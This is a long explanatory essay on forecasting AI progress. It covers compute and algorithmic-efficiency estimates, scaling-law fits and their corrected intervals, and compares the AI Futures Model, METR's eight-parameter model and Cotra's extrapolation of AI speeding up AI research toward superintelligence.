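Training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest training runs would be about 3,000 times bigger by 2030 if they grew fivefold a year. If chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, they would be only about 100 times bigger, so the largest runs would need a share of chips 30 times larger. Leading companies can still take a larger share, but Epoch AI expects that they may reach the limit within a few years. The growth of their compute would then depend on total chip production.

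Longer training runs have also increased training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute grew 4.8-fold a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), while the compute available in a run of fixed length grew only 3.2-fold (2.3 to 4.3). The remaining growth, about 1.5-fold a year, came from longer runs. It is likely to be limited, because few companies would want to wait several years for a model.

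### The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they infer it from how much compute different models needed for the same result. The standard reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), uses about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss on standard texts. It fits a formula in which loss falls as a model and its training data get bigger, and in which the same size and data give a lower loss each year.

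The compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Pooling the ten formulas that predicted best barely changed the median but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The wider interval is more suitable for forecasting because it includes uncertainty about which formula is right.

The uncertainty in such an interval compounds quickly. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year. Effective compute then grows by 4 × 2^(12/14), or about 7 times a year, with a halving time of 14 months, and by 4 × 2^(12/5), or about 21 times, with a halving time of 5 months. After three years, the totals are about 380 and 9,400. The gap between the two ends widens from a factor of about 3 after one year to about 25 after three, because an error in the growth rate applies again each year. The interval of 4 to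 6 for physical compute produces a much smaller spread, a factor of about 3.4 after three years.

### Revisions since 2024

The 2024 method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this assumption can bias estimates. If developers with better methods tend to train on less data, the fit will undervalue data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. As a first pass, Whitfill estimated that the method's estimated rate of algorithmic progress was about nine times too high. Taken literally, that would mean a halving time of more than six years.

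One way round the problem is to compare models that differ in compute and in little else. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2025 work on combining benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b,

where k is the return to compute and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k within families of Meta's Llama models, which share training methods, and got an average of 0.168. For leading systems, b rose by 0.297 a year. The same capability therefore needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year. However, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in the three families, and the implied rates ran from 1 to 50 times a year.

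Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption of equal efficiency. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, depended on its compute, release period and developer. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.4-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints. But the compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounted for 80% to 90% of their performance. Algorithms mattered more below the frontier, where major developers needed 50 times less compute to reach a modest score.

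### Gains that depend on scale

All of these methods treat A as one number that applies equally to small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

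The exception was the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, which current language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to about 10^22 operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and the better balance, which both depend on scale, made up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

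This makes the speed of algorithmic progress depend partly on how fast compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new architecture saves a factor of 10 at 10^18 operations, and that the saving doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year would then record efficiency gains of 52% a year without inventing anything, and the gains would stop when its compute stopped growing. The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern models whose efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to a standard Transformer.

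The weakness of this evidence is that it extrapolates from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 operations, or less for LSTMs, to runs of about 10^22. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different doubt. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for other improvements and found some.

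Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tried to separate the effects of algorithms and data in an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Going from the oldest recipe and dataset to the newest gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well below the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. They warn that small models may benefit unusually from clean data, and that the main value of better recipes may have been to make very large runs possible.

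The compute needed to run a finished model can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools an estimate of the rate for running models, derived from the prices of openly available models, with three estimates for training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon to measure performance.

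| Source | Method | Annual gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%, as listed by Epoch AI) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | Depends on scale and comparison |
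| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly for running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Judgement, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The narrowest interval comes from the experiment with the narrowest scope, which covers only the chosen recipes, texts and benchmarks at small scale. The highest central estimate is a personal guess, but it is meant to include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which most of the other estimates largely miss. A range of 1.5 to 10 covers every central estimate in the table. Compounded over three years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 300.

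### The research equation

To forecast A, instead of extending its past growth, a modeller needs an account of what produces it. Most use a version of the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research produces ideas. With both labour and experiments as inputs, it is

dA/dt = δ × (L^α × E^(1−α))^λ × A^(1−β).

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises, L is research labour, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The part in brackets is the total research input. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ × (research input)^λ / A^β. This rate rises with research input but falls as A grows, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

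Suppose that β is 1 and research input never changes. A then rises by the same amount each year, say from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Growth is 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. To keep it constant, research input has to keep growing. On a steady trend,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of research input,

where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple.

This relation explains why only some of the exponents are supported by data. Dividing a field's historical growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives the ratio λ/β. Many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio, so data from steady growth can't show which pair is correct. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the ratio: 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, the last with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

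Modellers mostly rely on judgement for the separate exponents. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa describes the parameter ranges as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around.

| Exponent | What it represents | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Labour's share in research input | At 0.25, doubling staff alone raises input by 19%, and doubling experiment compute alone raises it by 68% | Mainly judgement: 0.12 to 0.35 |
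| λ | Loss from duplicated work | At 0.8, doubling input makes progress 1.74 times as fast | Mainly judgement: 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find | At 0.5, once A has quadrupled, the same input produces half the percentage growth | Mainly judgement: 0.3 to 1 |
| λ/β | Growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in input | At 1, efficiency doubles each time input doubles | Growth data: about 0.8 to 4 |

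Even the ratio depends on what counts as an input. Tadepalli uses staff numbers, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year at leading companies, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. Efficiency has grown at a rate of 0.92, so the ratio is 1.07. If experiment compute also matters and has grown fourfold a year (a rate of 1.39), and labour's share is 0.25, then research input has grown at 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 1.39 = 1.25, and the ratio falls to 0.73. In many models of automated research, progress can accelerate without more compute only if this ratio is above 1, so the choice of inputs can determine whether these models allow such acceleration.

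The equation also assumes that labour and compute can be multiplied together, which means that enough compute can make up for any shortage of researchers. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how easily one can replace the other range from not at all to quite easily. Kwa defends multiplying them by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast, so the extreme cases hardly matter.

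Researchers have only just begun to measure the returns to research directly. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A modeller who tracked this cost over time could estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find on a single project. That estimate would cover only one small project, where contestants can test an idea cheaply, while a company may need a large run to test one.

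### From effective compute to performance

The last link in the model often has two stages. A scaling law relates loss to the size of a training run, and a second fit relates loss or compute to performance on tasks. The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

loss = U + P / N^p + Q / D^q.

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. U is the loss that would remain however large the run, and the other two terms are the added loss from a finite model and finite data. With the corrected values given below, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, reduces this to 1.92.

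A drop of 0.05 means little to a user, so the second stage is necessary. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. For time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation within families. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill's team had inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores.

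We can also combine two results from Ho and colleagues' 2025 work to relate the time horizon to effective compute, C. Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln C, and the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. The horizon therefore grows as C to the power 0.168 × 3.69, or 0.62. Ten times the effective compute gives a horizon about 4 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 3 times the effective compute.

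A modeller who puts a range on this exponent should vary the estimate of algorithmic progress with it. If compute contributes less than estimated, algorithms must have contributed more to produce the progress we observed. In the Llama 2 family, k was 0.20 and algorithms added 0.26 units of capability a year, compared with 0.12 and 0.40 in the Llama 3.1 family. These errors nearly cancel in a forecast that continues the trends in both compute and algorithms, but a forecast of progress without more compute would be about 50% higher with the Llama 3.1 figures than with the Llama 2 ones.

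### The Chinchilla intervals

Fitted exponents look precise, and readers rarely check their intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a compute budget C between model size and training data. In their formula, the best model size grows as C^a, where a = q / (p + q). Their fitted interval for a was 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the models from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure. When they refitted the formula, they got 0.513 for *a* with a standard error of 0.018. The 80% interval is therefore about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as in the original paper. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

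One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped too early. It also stopped early on each of the resampled datasets used to measure the uncertainty. The estimates hardly moved from their starting values, so they were close to one another and seemed more precise than they were.

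The central estimate was also wrong. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original fit gave an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20. DeepMind had used 20 because its two other methods of analysis supported that ratio. The correction therefore did not change the paper's advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found robust.

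*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more precise reading of the figure and got an interval more than 40 times as wide as the original. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each resampled fit from the final fitted values, a common shortcut. Modellers can guard against falsely narrow intervals by starting the fits from several points and checking whether the number of observations could support the precision.

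### What happens if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues used an input model to estimate how slower compute growth would affect time horizons, which a trend line alone can't show. They assumed that experiment compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. Slower compute growth then reduces effective compute in two ways, because training runs are smaller and fewer experiments mean less algorithmic progress. Because horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates, they concluded that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

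The model takes future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, while the simple trend reaches it in 2029. The delay grows to seven years at 80% success, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth therefore comes after the slowdown.

The assumption about labour strongly affects such a forecast. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, after a period in which algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year and horizons doubled every seven months. If only compute drives research, the horizon doubling time rises to 14 months. If labour has a 25% share and keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, with λ/β equal to 1, it rises to about 13 months. If algorithmic progress doesn't slow at all, it rises to only nine and a half months. Starting from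 12 hours, the horizon after three years would be about 70 hours in the first case and about 165 hours in the last.

AI systems that do research could push the outcome towards the last case, or beyond it. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes a runaway acceleration from software alone, so it can't be evidence against one. Patel and Han's result also matters here because, if much of the past gain came from better data, automated researchers might extend it by testing many more ways of filtering text. However, Patel and Han note that the stock of text to filter is finite.

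The dates in the 2025 forecast already look late. According to Tadepalli, METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to 167 hours, or one working month, around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. The same model would now predict almost no delay for that milestone and would place the delay at longer horizons.

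## How much detail a model should have

Whitfill and colleagues modelled what happens if compute growth slows, but did not include AI systems speeding up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating. Forecasters who include this feedback disagree about how much else to include. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 has 33 parameters. METR published a model with 8 in February 2026, and in November Ajeya Cotra derived a forecast from one measured speed-up with a few lines of arithmetic.

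### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI progress into three stages. The first is the automation of coding, which ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is the automation of research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that also matches the best human researcher's taste, making human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

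The inputs are projections of a leading company's compute and staff, plus estimates of what AI can do today. At each step of simulated time, the model adds up the coding done by people and AI agents and combines it with the compute available for experiments to get the rate at which the company can run experiments. It multiplies that rate by research taste to get research effort, then uses a version of Jones's equation to calculate how much that effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more of the coding and has better research taste in the next step.

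The predicted date of the Automated Coder depends on METR's time horizons. The forecasters convert METR's trend over time into a trend against effective compute. They then guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% success, and extend the trend until it reaches that horizon. This gives the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. They model the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-curve from today's estimated level to that point.

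Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Going from a month to a century takes about ten doublings, or nearly five years at the 5.5 months per doubling that the forecasters then assumed. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and companies' own work adds to the doubt. If an Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon on real work, and horizons there are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, the benchmark trend reaches the milestone about five doublings too early.

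The forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last, and they think it should. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length is most naturally read as having an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Suppose the horizon must grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and the first doubling takes 4 months. If all ten take equally long, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. According to METR, the parameter for this effect can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to a steady exponential delayed the milestone from 2029 to 2034. Both curves fit METR's measurements about equally well, so the choice between them depends mostly on the argument about infinite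 horizons.

After the Automated Coder, the model stops using horizons and relies on research taste instead. It originally gave researchers at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and it extends the same curve to AI. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, before the model's upper limits on taste take effect. This figure can't be checked against a real case, because no researcher has ever been that far above the median.

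Whether each doubling of the research speed-up then comes faster than the last depends on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly further progress gets harder, and the two rates are close. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further progress require 2^0.315, or 1.24, times as much research effort, while the resulting AI has only 2^0.248, or 1.19, times as much taste. Better taste alone doesn't make up for the added difficulty, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes about 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. If the first takes six months, five doublings take 45 months when each is 20% longer than the last, and 17 months when each is 30% shorter, which was roughly the setting in the project's earlier model.

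These sensitivities make the range of results very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's model runs gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, which Lifland raised to 30%.

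The forecasters don't claim that the detail makes their model reliable. Only some of the parameter values come from data. They call the rest intuitive guesses, which visitors to their website can change. They argue that anyone forecasting AI weighs many considerations anyway, and that a model makes this weighing visible and shows which arguments matter most. Kokotajlo added that he didn't trust the model much, even for dates, but trusted no other single method more.

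### METR's eight-parameter model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa keeps the central feedback and drops most of the rest. With the same symbols as in Jones's equation, and C now standing for the company's compute in general, the model is

dA/dt = δ × [(L / (1 − f))^α × C^(1−α)]^λ × A^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (A × C / H)^v.

Here f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and H is the effective compute at which it can do half of them. Staff work only on the remaining tasks. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, four times as many people are available for each of the others, so effective labour is four times as large. Kwa assumes that AI is never the bottleneck. The exponent v controls how quickly AI takes over tasks as it becomes more capable.

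Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks and algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Kwa also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that staff numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. The range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2.

With middle values, we can nearly do the forecast by hand. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises the odds, f / (1 − f), from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold. If 1/v is 2.85, this takes about 2 million (165^2.85) times as much effective compute. At the starting growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. It would take three years if 1/v were 1.5, and more than eight if it were 4.2.

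The note's summary gives the median of Kwa's simulations as late 2032, while its list of observations gives mid-2032. Both dates are later than the hand calculation's, so slower growth in compute and staff, together with the rising difficulty of finding ideas, must outweigh the help from automation. Automation helps surprisingly little in this model. At 99% automation, labour is multiplied by 100, but with middle values for α and λ, research input rises only by a factor of 100^0.21, or 2.6. Kwa notes that growth in compute adds more to research output than growth in labour does.

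Most of the note's 40 plotted simulation paths reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The parameters 1/v and β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) delay 99% automation the most. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median date of only 2034, and Kwa found that getting past 2036 takes high values of both parameters.

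Kwa left several things out of the model deliberately. It doesn't use time horizons because Kwa thinks long ones are too poorly defined for so much of a forecast to depend on them. It doesn't model research taste separately, so it can't show what happens after AI surpasses the best researchers. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas in the AI Futures Model the S-curve for coding levels off at 105% by default so that it can cross 100%. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. Most of these choices make the forecast later, but multiplying labour and compute together, as in Jones's equation, makes it earlier.

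Kwa defends the small model on the grounds that complex ones, though sometimes more accurate, are more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. The work took about 15 hours, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates. But Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too strong. The results cluster partly because the model includes so few possible causes of delay. Lifland's 10% chance of no Automated Coder before 2085 allows for obstacles that neither model includes and that the eight parameter ranges don't cover.

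### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra started from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and worked backwards to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers.

Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, and METR found no sign that faster growth in training compute explains the doubling in the pace of progress. The pace of algorithmic progress must therefore have more than doubled. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, it must have tripled, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

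Algorithmic progress depends in turn on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute hasn't grown unusually fast, labour's contribution must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. This is like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because more people interfere with each other's work.

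If AI that is already this helpful builds better AI, the speed-up should grow. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. In the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. As a simplified version of the extrapolation, suppose that every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth then takes 6 months, the following two 3 months, and so on, so the infinite series fits into 12 months. But if every two years' worth only adds 1 to the pace, taking it from 2 to 3 and then 4 times the old pace, the next 12 months contain about 3.3 years' worth of progress, which is fast but far from an explosion. We can't determine which rule is right from a single measurement of the pace.

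Cotra calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, but describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain, with much higher and lower values plausible, and does not rely on it as a forecast. If shares are equal throughout, METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 for the change of pace implies that labour's contribution rose between 2.6- and 25-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra found it reassuring that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12, though the figure came from informal polls.

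| | AI Futures Model | METR's model | Cotra's extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 33 parameters | 8 parameters | About 4 assumptions |
| Inputs | Compute, staff, time horizons, research taste | Compute, staff, current automation and growth in efficiency | Measured change of pace, weights of algorithms and labour |
| Output | Dates of milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | Share of AI research that AI can do over time | Speed-up of researchers now, and superintelligence within a year if it compounds |
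| Spread | Automated Coder: 10% by mid-2027, 90% by 2085 (Lifland, December 2025) | 99% automation mostly by the mid-2030s | No interval |
| What drives the result | Whether horizon doublings get easier, the horizon required, how fast taste improves | Difficulty of finding ideas, speed of automation | Weight of labour, form of the compounding |

### From AI 2027 to the November forecast

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions, so we can see why its forecasts changed. The revisions start from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and suggests treating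 the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 | Changed structure |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | New data |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and some new data |
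| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | New data |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because a superhuman coder has to be faster and cheaper to run than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher can do much more than either. The November forecast therefore moved by more than the difference between the dates.

In December 2025 the forecasters compared the old and new models on one milestone, the superhuman coder. With median settings, the predicted date moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from AI having a smaller effect on research in the new model before coding is fully automated. Counting experiment compute as an input added a year, and so did slower projected growth in compute and staff. The remaining year came from revised parameter estimates, and only about 0.6 years of that reflected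 measured horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than expected.

Part of the change corrected mistakes. The forecasters hadn't noticed that the old model assumed software progress never gets harder. Under that assumption, a permanent doubling of research speed would double the growth rate forever. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the milestone.

Three months later the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's revised task suite and results from newly tested systems, including a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 with a very wide confidence interval. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus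 4.6 so impressive. At 4 months per doubling on a steady exponential, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. New data prompted the change, but it was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which measuring horizons could not have settled.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a better basis for their forecasts than time horizons, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) and company revenue. It also included a three-parameter version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra work due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 at the Automated Coder, and that the extra work doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May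 2028.

This model is small enough to test by changing one input at a time. If the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median value, the date moves only to September 2028. This is partly why the forecasters prefer uplift to time horizons. Today's uplift matters more. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, taken from METR's trial of developers, delays the milestone to spring 2030. The doubling time is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's employees showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the AI Futures Project notes that the earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean from another survey.

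All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. It was a weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and the rest of the model was the same. They acknowledged that they might have unintentionally steered towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing values for the full one.

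The August update also corrected the model's structure. A company can't use a better algorithm until it has trained a new system with it, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the project's original scenario and found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

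METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had been very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's August settings. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched this speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the matching histories had been accelerating faster than that. A linear extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

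All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

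We have good reason to distrust the February date in particular, because the filter kept histories that had been improbable under the model, and these have unusual combinations of parameters. If something outside the model caused part of the speed-up, the surviving histories match the data for the wrong reason, and the error carries over to their later dates. The simple extrapolations also depend on METR's estimate, but they depend less on how 33 parameters combine.

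### What the extra parameters buy

METR's small model would probably have failed to predict the November surprise, as the large model did. If we count capability as the logarithm of effective compute, middle values for the small model's parameters imply that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.1 in November 2026. Choosing the most favourable values for current automation, its growth and the weight of labour raises this only to about 1.5. Expert judgement did no better. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra's extrapolation couldn't fail this test because it starts from the measurement.

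The fault is easier to find in METR's model. Lifland and colleagues couldn't identify it, which is unsurprising, since many different changes to a model with 33 parameters would produce 1.7. With METR's model, there are few possible explanations: AI could do more of the work than Kwa assumed, labour has more weight than Kwa assumed, or the measurement is wrong.

The history of the forecasts also supports using detailed models. The forecasters' earlier, cruder model neglected diminishing returns, and the error survived because no equation in it represented how hard ideas are to find. Adding one made the assumption visible, and correcting it moved their forecast later by a good part of two years. Detail also lets forecasters use more kinds of new evidence. In August, an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise two parameters, the speed at which AI's taste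 improves and the advantage of top researchers over the median. METR's model has no parameter that such a result could change.

Separate stages also let critics be specific. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the METR report is evidence about the automation of AI research, but disputes the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from fields outside AI research, which take time to collect, and the METR report isn't evidence about that step. The AI Futures Model has an explicit stage that translates research ability into general ability, though its forecasters admit it does so very roughly, so Tadepalli can point to the exact step in dispute. Cotra's arithmetic relies on the same assumption, but readers have to notice that "superintelligence" has replaced "faster AI research".

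A model can also be detailed in only one part. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, splits the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the first link but strengthens the second only a little, because compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. Anyone who doubts that AI did the work must instead conclude that research effort now yields more progress than before. Davidson's timelines became much shorter, but his probability of an intelligence explosion rose only moderately. A model with a single overall growth rate would not separate these two updates.

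Small models also make it easy to find a disagreement about labour's weight in research, which Cotra puts at half and Kwa at 12% to 35%. For algorithms to progress two to three times as fast, labour's contribution would need to have risen 4- to 9-fold by Cotra's calculation, but 27- to 180-fold with Kwa's middle values. Anthropic staff's figure of about 12 is closer to Cotra's. But Tadepalli suspects that growth in experiment compute drove much of the acceleration, in which case AI may have helped researchers far less than either calculation implies. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much compute its researchers used for experiments before and after October 2025. In the AI Futures Model, labour's weight depends jointly on the penalty for parallel work, the returns to experiment compute and how easily labour and compute can replace each other, so a reader would have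 to run the model to discover that its assumptions favour one side of this disagreement.

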